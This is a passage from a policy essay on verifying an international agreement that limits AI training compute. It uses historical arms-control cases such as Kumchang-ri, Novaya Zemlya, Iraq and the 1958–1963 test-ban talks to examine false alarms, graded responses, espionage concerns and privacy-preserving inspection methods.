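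The draft treaty would make it easier to act quickly by letting any member take "protective actions" when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. Members should use them only as a last resort, after trying sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Under worst-case assumptions, almost any suspected run would qualify for that exception.

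As safeguards, the draft treaty requires a state that acts to publish its reasons and stop when the threat is gone, and has the executive council review whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But the council can do this only afterwards, and the two countries that would run it are also the most likely attacker and target. The draft also asks members not to regard a measured protective action as a provocation, which would be hard for a government whose data centre a rival had just bombed by mistake.

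Three alarms about weapons programmes, all at least partly false, show how governments behave while they are unsure. Other alarms, such as the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar, were correct, so these three cases do not indicate how often alarms are false.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies suspected North Korea of building a secret underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had promised in 1994 to freeze its nuclear weapons programme, so a hidden reactor would have broken the agreement. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had dug out so much soil that some observers thought the site could hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Nearby dams and a pipeline looked like parts of a cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists quotes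 a much more confident claim that North Korea would soon make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

The alarm led members of Congress to threaten to stop paying for the fuel oil that the United States was supplying under the 1994 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. Congress eventually approved $35 million, on condition that the president certify that North Korea was not conducting nuclear activities outside the agreement.

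Inspectors needed North Korea's permission to enter, and getting it took four rounds of talks. North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million. The United States refused to pay for access but agreed to a project to improve potato farming. It also continued to send food, which it described as purely humanitarian. On 17 May 1999, the day before the inspection team set out, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced another 400,000 tons (Nautilus Institute, *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 May 1999*, 1999). That brought the year's total to 600,000 tons, which NTI values at about $300 million. North Korea may well have received the price it had asked for, although many of its people needed the food anyway.

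The fourteen-member team spent three days at the site, measuring and filming the tunnels. According to the U.S. State Department's account, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. The State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000) reports that a team returned a year later and found the site unchanged. It remained unclear what North Korea had meant to put in the tunnels.

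The tunnel was empty, although North Korea's secrecy and its demand for money had looked like signs of guilt. The inspections also cleared only that one site. The United States had spent nine months and much diplomatic effort on the wrong place. At around the same time, the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was supplying North Korea with centrifuges for enriching uranium.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

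On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. According to *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), a report by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, early analysis suggested that the tremor might have occurred on land and that its signals resembled an explosion's. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts initially told senior officials it was a nuclear explosion. Russia called the tremor an earthquake and demanded an apology.

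The analysts had some reason to be suspicious, because Russia was conducting weapons-related experiments at the test site in the same month, but those experiments had nothing to do with the tremor. A similar coincidence could easily mislead monitors of an AI agreement. If a company bought cooling equipment in the same month that an informant reported a secret project nearby, each would make the other look more significant.

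The seismologists Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim (1997) thought the answer had been clear within days. They pointed out that every estimate of the location put the tremor under the Kara Sea, where the water was about 400 metres deep. A secret test there would have required a huge drilling operation. The nearest station in the treaty's monitoring network was out of action that day, so seismologists used recordings from another station, in northern Finland. These showed the balance of fast and slow waves typical of earthquakes. The gap between the arrival of the fast and slow waves was also about eight seconds longer than it had been after an explosion at the test site in 1990. That gap grows with distance, so the tremor must have been farther from the station than the test site was.

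The Finnish recordings helped show that an event was not a nuclear test, without making a real test any harder to detect. Richards and Kim concluded that seismologists could detect events near the site down to magnitude 3 or lower. An unmuffled nuclear test of magnitude 3 would have an explosive power of about a twentieth of a kiloton.

Officials took much longer to be convinced. They were still calling the event "unresolved" in late September, when President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate. On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA announced that the event was not nuclear and "almost certainly" had no connection with the test site. The agency's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) still left open whether it had been an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

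The test ban's reputation suffered, although nobody paid for access or threatened force. The Washington Times published the accusation 12 days after the tremor, and FAS (1997) expected the event to play a key part in the debate over whether the treaty could be verified. Some opponents cited the tremor as evidence that the treaty couldn't be verified, although the monitoring network had located it automatically in about an hour. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 for several reasons.

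### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the 2003 invasion, the American and British governments accused Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons and of reviving its nuclear programme. They had grounds for suspicion. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and it had never fully accounted for the weapons it claimed to have destroyed. It had also tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for uranium centrifuges.

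UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In less than four months, a team under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA reported on 7 March 2003 that the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets and that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The same day, Blix told the Security Council that verifying the remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The invasion began less than two weeks later.

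American searchers then spent well over a year looking for the weapons. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

Supporters of invading Iraq had argued from the worst case. President Bush said in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney had gone further in November 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. In the example with 20,000 sites, an alarm that has survived only one check has about a 1% chance of being real, so a government that followed Cheney's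 rule would treat all 202 flagged sites as violations.

Cheney's rule goes beyond the worst-case standard, which doesn't assume that every suspected run exists. But someone used to ignoring one probability may find it easy to ignore the other. Iraq is also an imperfect example of a false alarm leading to war, because historians disagree about how much the suspected weapons mattered to the decision, and some supporters had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years. Still, the suspicion made the case for war much easier to present, and a government that wants to leave an AI agreement could use an unresolved alarm in the same way.

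### Graded responses

The obvious reply is that governments do not have to choose between ignoring an alarm and going to war over it. They can agree in advance on a series of steps, each more demanding than the one before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests five for ambiguous findings:

- Ask the other side for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts.
- Investigate the particular organisation, site or employees in question, for example by sampling more of their chips.
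- Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to letting foreign inspectors read the developer's code.
- In extreme cases, demand that the other side switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
- Impose part of a penalty, or threaten it with some probability, so that nobody can build up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones.

Asking operators for explanations would probably clear most false alarms with little effort. A cryptocurrency mine can show its records, for example, or a hospital its wards. If explanations settled 90% of the 200 false alarms, inspectors would have 20 left to visit, which one year's inspection quota would cover. Focused investigations also give honest operators a reason to keep careful records, since poor ones would attract unwelcome visits.

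Monitors face a harder decision when a government refuses to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that they could presume a violation, as they can under nuclear agreements. But innocent governments also refuse, to protect military secrets or to keep an enemy guessing. American investigators later concluded, for example, that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons. Suppose 90% of violators and 30% of innocent governments would refuse an inspection. A refusal would then triple the odds that an alarm is real, raising the chance from 0.9% to 2.8%. That is enough to justify asking again, but far from proof of a violation.

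Partial penalties have a similar weakness. They make sense when an alarm is about as likely to be real as not, but if fewer than 1% of alarms are real, nearly everyone penalized is innocent.

Supporters of a stricter approach can object that graded steps give a hidden project more time. The draft treaty sets tight deadlines to limit the delay. A government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the executive council immediately approves an inspection, the 24-hour deadline for access means inspectors could arrive about six days after the complaint.

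Six days is too long to stop some runs, since a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's limit in 1.2 days. The procedure works much better with a higher limit, such as 10²⁷ operations, which a site ten times as large would need 117 days to reach. If inspectors received an alarm on day 90, they could still arrive three weeks before the run reached that limit. This would not leave enough time for an inquiry as slow as the one into the Novaya Zemlya tremor.

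However, a project that finishes a run may still lack a decisive advantage. In the earlier example, a project with 500,000 hidden chips needed 4.8 years just to match developers who had halted. Even a delay of nine months, which is how long it took to get inspectors into Kumchang-ri, would usually leave time to respond, unless the alarm came late. If monitors first noticed the 500,000-chip project after four years, they would have less than ten months before it caught up, and they might not know how long it had been running.

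The time available to respond could shrink to weeks if AI research had become self-sustaining and declared developers had been idle for years. The objection to graded responses is strong only in that situation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen when monitors detect a violation. Negotiators would need to settle this before the first alarm, while neither side knows which of them it will involve.

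Temporarily shutting down a declared data centre can give inspectors time to investigate. At the earlier estimate of $1.7 million a day for a site with 100,000 H100s, an 80-day pause would waste about $136 million of the chips' value. This is expensive for a false alarm but tiny compared with the cost of a war, and the parties could agree to compensate owners if the alarm proved false. At a suspected undeclared site, the host government may deny that there are any chips to switch off. Inspectors could ask it to cut most of the building's power until they arrive, which a warehouse could tolerate much more easily than a hospital.

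## What inspections reveal and the charge of espionage

Clearing up an alarm usually means letting foreigners inspect something, such as a building, a computer log or a list of employees. They will learn whether the suspicion was right, but also collateral information, which is anything monitoring reveals beyond whether a party is complying. Governments often refuse access for this reason, or say they do.

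### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because inspectors checking for cheating would also see where a state is weak. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go everywhere.

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. An agreement between them has to meet two conditions:

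- **Transparency:** the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile.
- **Security:** the watching state must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking, or by racing to arm, than by keeping the agreement.

The security condition is less obvious. Exposure is harmful only if the other side might exploit what it learns, but no government can fully convince others that it won't.

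If we ignore the discounting of future benefits, cheating doesn't pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given month, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement is worth compared with having none, G is what the cheater would gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The cheater loses the agreement's benefits if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because success ends the agreement.

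Suppose λ is 2%, S is 25 and k is 1 (all invented figures). Monitors then need a 35% chance of detection each month if G is 500, and 76% if G is 1,000. If any access giving more than 60% would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, an agreement is possible when G is 500 but not when it is 1,000. Assuming that any hidden run would be decisive means setting G very high, so the worst-case standard requires more access without making that access any safer. In the full model, a larger G also lowers the limit on safe access, because the potential cheater needs a better offer to stay honest, which leaves the watching state with less to lose by breaking the agreement.

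The conflict between inspection and secrecy is mild when few secrets lie near the thing being limited. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The shortage was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it.

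The archives show convincingly that officials worried about exposure, but they are weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because officials usually had other motives too. In 1964, for example, the Soviet Union rejected inspections under a proposed freeze on missiles, but Coe and Vaynman note that the freeze would also have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

### What a data centre gives away

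Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more unrelated information when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
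|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Nuclear plants fall outside it because they are isolated from most other activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but raised no concern about their armed forces.

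Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI seems too pessimistic for limits on training compute. They had in mind military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A compute threshold depends on the size of a training run, which is easier to check than its purpose. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places data centres between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are large and visible but may do commercial, intelligence and military work on the same chips. Each kind of access would therefore reveal more than compliance.

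| Access | What it shows about compliance | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Whether chips are where their owner declared them | National computing capacity, shortages and foreign suppliers |
| Network traffic | Whether chips are working together on one large run | How a developer organises training, when customers are active and where an attacker might get in |
| Workloads | What a run is doing and how much computation it has used | Code, data, model weights and secret government work |
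| Staff interviews | Whether employees know of undeclared projects | Who has rare skills, who is unhappy and who might sell secrets |
| Visits to military sites | Whether a base contains a hidden cluster | Layout, defences, unrelated weapons and possible targets |

Even a chip inventory could be awkward for China. If smugglers brought in about a third of the country's computing capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, an accurate inventory would show American officials what they had missed and help them close the smuggling routes. China might therefore refuse to provide one even if it did not intend to carry out a hidden run, unless the agreement included an amnesty for chips already in the country.

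Workloads are the most commercially valuable secret. A rival who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would get the model without paying to train it. An intelligence service could also use staff interviews to choose whom to recruit.

Inspectors can also learn a lot by combining harmless-looking records. Daley points out that repeated compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could compare these with satellite images and with data on hiring and purchases. They could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI systems, so a host can't know how much it is giving away.

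### Why a request for wide access is ambiguous

A government that fears cheating wants to read workloads, question staff and visit military bases, because a cheater would put a hidden run wherever inspectors couldn't go. It would ask for the same things if it wanted to spy.

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an American request for wide access is mainly a cover for spying. If the United States would make the request in either case, receiving it tells them nothing, and the chance is still 30%. They would learn more by offering a narrower check that answers the same question, such as a meter that measures total computation and nothing else. Suppose a government worried only about cheating would accept this 80% of the time, and a government bent on spying 30% of the time. A refusal would raise the chance of spying to 60%, and an acceptance would lower it to 14%. (The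 figures are invented.)

The test also applies to the host. A host that refuses an inspection but proposes another way to settle the question is more believable than one that simply refuses. However, the alternative has to actually settle the question, and governments rarely have a single motive. A foreign ministry may want reassurance while an intelligence agency wants targets, and both can use the same inspectors.

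### Soviet objections

The Soviet Union faced such a request in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous atomic plants, and its inspectors would search for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the bomb first, and his government objected that the authority would interfere in the whole Soviet economy.

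The Soviet Union had a bomb program to hide, and its scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, six days before the commission approved the American plan. But its fear of spying was also reasonable. American planners knew so little about Soviet industry that they chose bombing targets partly from captured German wartime photographs, and inspectors looking for uranium plants would have filled many of the gaps. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered a narrower alternative, with periodic inspections of declared facilities and special investigations of suspected violations, but this was a weak way to find undeclared plants.

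At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower made a simpler proposal, which became known as Open Skies. Each side would give the other plans of its military bases and let it photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it a "bald espionage plot". The United States certainly wanted the photographs. Eisenhower had approved the U-2 spy plane eight months before the summit, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Its pictures helped to show that the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than many Americans had feared. Khrushchev was hiding Soviet weakness and military targets rather than a violation, since no treaty limited bombers.

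Soviet leaders do not seem to have objected to inspection on principle. In 1959 they accepted on-site inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, which would reveal almost nothing about Soviet forces. Around the same time, Coe and Vaynman recount, they rejected mandatory inspections under a nuclear test ban as espionage. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, their main concern was military, because inspectors could collect information about targets, but they also disliked having any authority on Soviet soil that they didn't control.

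By the 1980s, the charge of espionage had become partly an excuse. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". The generals had as much reason to hide these problems from Mikhail Gorbachev as from the Americans. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. States that expect deception may then, she argues, take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

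### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iraq is the clearest case of a state whose fears of espionage were justified. The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for forbidden weapons from 1991 to 1998, depended on experts and equipment lent by governments. According to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman draw on, the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's work to listen to Iraqi communications, and officials acknowledged part of this.

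Saddam Hussein's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so questioning its staff about concealment would also expose how he was protected. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

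This casts doubt on the American investigators' theory that Saddam was trying to keep Iran unsure about his weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for it and a good deal against it. But American officials had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme until a defection in 1995, and its behaviour looked much the same once it had nothing important left to hide.

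Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have allowed full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is too confident, since some of the war's supporters wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. But the spying clearly damaged inspections. In 1999 the UN replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Iraq let them into a palace within a week of their first inspections in 2002, though the threat of invasion probably mattered more than the change in staffing.

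### China and the test ban

China raised the same concern during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which ended in 1996. The United States wanted governments to be able to use their own intelligence when requesting an on-site inspection. China objected that this favoured countries with the best satellites and could provide cover for spying. It also wanted inspections to require a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 votes. The United States preferred a lower threshold, and they settled on 30 votes.

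The treaty lets governments use national technical means, provided they respect international law and other states' sovereignty. It limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and allows the host to cover sensitive equipment. When China signed in September 1996, it declared that it opposed abuses of verification, "including the use of espionage or human intelligence".

China's fear of espionage looks mostly sincere. It objected to particular rules, obtained part of what it wanted and signed. A government using espionage as an excuse to avoid the treaty would have had little reason to compromise. But a high voting threshold for inspections would also protect a state that cheated, and China had finished its last series of nuclear tests only two months before signing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is not in force, so nobody has used its inspection rules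 to investigate a real suspicion. China has accepted hundreds of routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that it does not object to foreign inspectors in general.

### The H20 dispute

A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly AI chips can draw a charge of espionage. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for sale in China within American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April and reversed the decision in July. In the meantime, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification.

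On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. The agency cited the American calls for chip tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone control them remotely, and its chief security officer argued on 5 August that building in such features would help hackers.

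About a week later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices into some shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The devices weren't part of the chips' design, so the report didn't confirm the accusation. But it made Nvidia's denial less reassuring, because it suggested that the US government could interfere with the equipment without the company's help. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had already shown American intelligence agents intercepting network equipment on its way to customers.

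The Chinese government also had commercial reasons to make the accusation. It wanted companies to buy chips from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and in August officials discouraged them from using the H20. In September regulators reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. If security had been the only concern, independent testing of the chips would have been a more direct response. The security concern and the industrial policy supported each other, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

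In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had developed optional software that could help data-centre operators locate their chips. An agreement might use similar software to check inventories. But if American law required the software and an American company wrote it, Chinese officials could easily repeat the 2025 accusation, whether or not they believed it. American officials would presumably react the same way to a Chinese monitoring device in an American data centre.

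### American fears of exposure

American governments have often demanded access that they would not have granted in return. During the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused at first, but by 1987 it was offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans now proposed that inspectors stop at the gates. American officials then had to consider that Soviet inspectors might study their stealth technology and radar. Critics called the original idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect even a cereal factory. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

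Coe and Vaynman report that the United States also sometimes proposed inspections expecting the Soviets to refuse and look bad. A government that requests wide access may therefore want a refusal rather than reassurance or secrets.

Other American objections were more consistent. Vaynman and Volpe found that in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting satellites for hidden weapons could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. In the 1990s the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian biological facilities, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme, even though it had discovered a huge illegal Soviet weapons programme.

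The United States might well react in the same way to inspections of AI developers, because its companies lead the field and have more to lose from a leak. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that President Trump did not want to share the American technological lead with China. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After signing it, the administration would find it hard to explain to the Senate why Chinese inspectors should read an American company's training code.

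### Equal treatment and managed access

The simplest reply to the charge of espionage is that both sides would have to accept the same inspections. This discourages excessive demands. In the missile talks, the United States asked for less once it expected to receive Soviet inspectors. But the same inspections can reveal more about one side than the other. The CIA estimated in 1951 that detailed inspections of atomic research would help the Soviet Union most, because it had little other information about the American programme. On general conditions such as the economy and military training, the United States would learn more, because Soviet society was so closed. Under an AI agreement, American developers would probably have more valuable methods to lose, while China might reveal more about its government and its dependence on foreign chips.

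Managed access means letting inspectors answer their question while the host hides everything else. Inspections under the INF Treaty are an example. One Soviet factory made the SS-25 missile, which the treaty allowed, and inspectors had to check that no banned SS-20s were leaving the factory. The first stages of the two missiles were nearly identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors didn't have to see the rest of the missile. The United States knew that some violations might go undetected but judged the system good enough. The Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

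At a data centre, the host could keep inspectors out of a few rooms used for secret work. Whether this is safe depends on how many operations the treaty allows in a single run. If the host closed off 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a hidden run on those 5,000 could reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.3 days at the draft treaty's assumed speed, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷. A high limit therefore lets governments keep far more of their work secret.

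A neutral inspectorate could also limit what each side learns by reporting only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the inspectorate's impartiality or fear that a rival has infiltrated it, as happened in Iraq. Few countries have enough AI experts to staff an inspectorate without borrowing from the United States, China or their companies.

### Equipment that both sides trust

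A machine can reveal less than a human inspector would, but both sides have to trust it. The host fears that the device will transmit secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to report compliance. The usual solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which ones to use and which to take apart. If the host had rigged five out of ten, an inspector who dismantled five would have a 1 in 252 chance of missing all the rigged ones. If the host had rigged only one, the inspector would have a 50% chance of finding it. This works less well for chips, because a malicious change to a circuit may be too small to find.

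Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 that included designing a device to check nuclear warheads. The device measured radiation but displayed only a green or red light. The project showed that two countries could design such a device together, although they were close allies and Norway has no warheads to protect.

Working with more hostile partners would be harder but might be worth starting early. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which appeared on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, ask how to develop verification methods that both countries trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research, testing, and discussions with officials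 and industry. It is encouraging that Chinese and American researchers are working on the problem together, but their paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

### Proofs that hide the data

A developer can use cryptography to prove a claim about a computation without revealing the computation. At the start of a training run, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of its code and data, then add fingerprints of the model's state during training. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the original, but the developer can't later swap in something different without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors could then choose random steps of the run for a sealed computer to repeat, and they would see only whether the results matched.

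A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing the inspector that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. In 2016, a team led by Princeton physicists demonstrated a physical version for checking warheads. The host preloads a set of detectors with the "negative" of a genuine warhead's neutron image, and inspectors then shine neutrons through the object they are checking. If the object matches the genuine warhead, the two images cancel out and leave a uniform picture. The method worked in tests that used patterns of metal cubes instead of real warheads.

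Similar proofs for AI training exist only on a very small scale. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1 has about 40,000 times as many parameters, and a large training run takes many thousands of steps.

Confidential computing is much faster. It keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it and produces a signed statement of what software is running. Nvidia's H100 and later chips support it, and it can already verify some less sensitive computations. But in October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal the secret keys used to sign these statements, so an attacker could forge them. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre always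 has. Verifying the most sensitive work would need much stronger protection against tampering.

Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of particular, well-defined events, but it doesn't follow that cryptography can verify a whole agreement, which also has to cover undeclared chips.

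Daley proposes a broader requirement. He calls a monitoring system filterable if it can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to specify whom they are protecting the information from and limit how long anyone can store it. They would also have to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions and combine the answers with other sources. He says recent work has measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state.

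Testing for repeated questions matters because even yes-or-no answers reveal more when combined. If monitors learned every day whether a site was running a large training job, a year of answers would show when each major run began and how long it took. Quarterly answers would reveal much less but slow detection. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 117 days to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations, so a quarterly report would leave at least 26 days to react. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a quarterly report would be useless as a warning.

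Filtering helps least at a suspected military site. If the host denies having any computers there, it has no declared computation to prove anything about, so inspectors need another way to check. One method that could keep the contents of the rooms secret is to measure the electricity entering the building. A site that draws less than 1 MW can't run more than about 1,000 H100s, which is far too few for a run of 10²⁷ operations but enough for one of 10²⁴. Inspectors would still have to check for generators and hidden cables, and the limit on power would have to fall as chips became more efficient.

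## Whether strict standards can be agreed

A government that fears what inspectors might learn can refuse to sign, so a stricter standard reduces the danger from hidden runs only if the other side accepts it. Governments are usually less likely to accept a standard as it gets stricter.

A standard is negotiable if it is strict enough for each side to trust and mild enough for each side to accept. Each government has a lowest detection probability that it would trust and a highest one that it would tolerate, given the access involved. A negotiable standard exists only if

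the higher of the two minimums ≤ the lower of the two maximums.

Suppose the United States wouldn't trust anything below 85%, and China wouldn't tolerate the access needed for anything above 80%. No standard satisfies both, even if both sincerely want an agreement. If better equipment let inspectors reach 90% without seeing any more than before, any standard from 85% to 90% would do. (The figures are invented.)

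Domestic approval narrows the range further. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the senator who casts the deciding vote may want a much higher minimum than the president does. In 1985, Allan Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, concluded that there was no general answer to how much verification is enough and that negotiators had to settle the question for each agreement.

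### The test-ban talks of 1958–1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent five years looking for a strict detection standard for a ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) contains dozens of declassified American documents that show how the talks went.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But seismometer readings can't always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so somebody would sometimes have to visit the site. The experts left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to inspect. All three countries stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating.

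Within months, the American government lost confidence in the experts' findings. Its scientists announced in January 1959 that new data from underground tests in Nevada suggested that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion and disputed the numbers. They were right about the numbers, because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. The analysis was so secret that nobody discovered the mistake for several years.

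Critics of a ban also had a theory that a country could cheat by testing in a large underground cavity. An explosion in a narrow shaft crushes the surrounding rock and sends a strong shock through the ground, but in a large enough cavity the blast spreads out before it reaches the walls and shakes them much less. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. But even a 10-kiloton test needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere roughly 124 metres across.

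American officials disagreed about whether anyone could dig the cavity needed to muffle a nuclear test. John McCloy, who advised the State Department on disarmament, thought the difficulties were "almost insurmountable". Harold Brown, a scientific adviser at the talks and later defense secretary, wrote in December 1959 that muffling a test this way was "much easier than had been thought". A small American test in a Mississippi salt cavity confirmed the physics in 1966. But as Daley points out, the method's practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty and risks of cheating.

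### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections became the main dispute. In June 1959, American officials discussed a quota of 100 a year, and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that might not be enough. The following month, President Eisenhower's science adviser told him that unless the United States inspected about 1,715 tremors a year, it would have a negligible chance of identifying even one test in a series below five kilotons. The estimate of 1,715 relied on the mistaken earthquake data.

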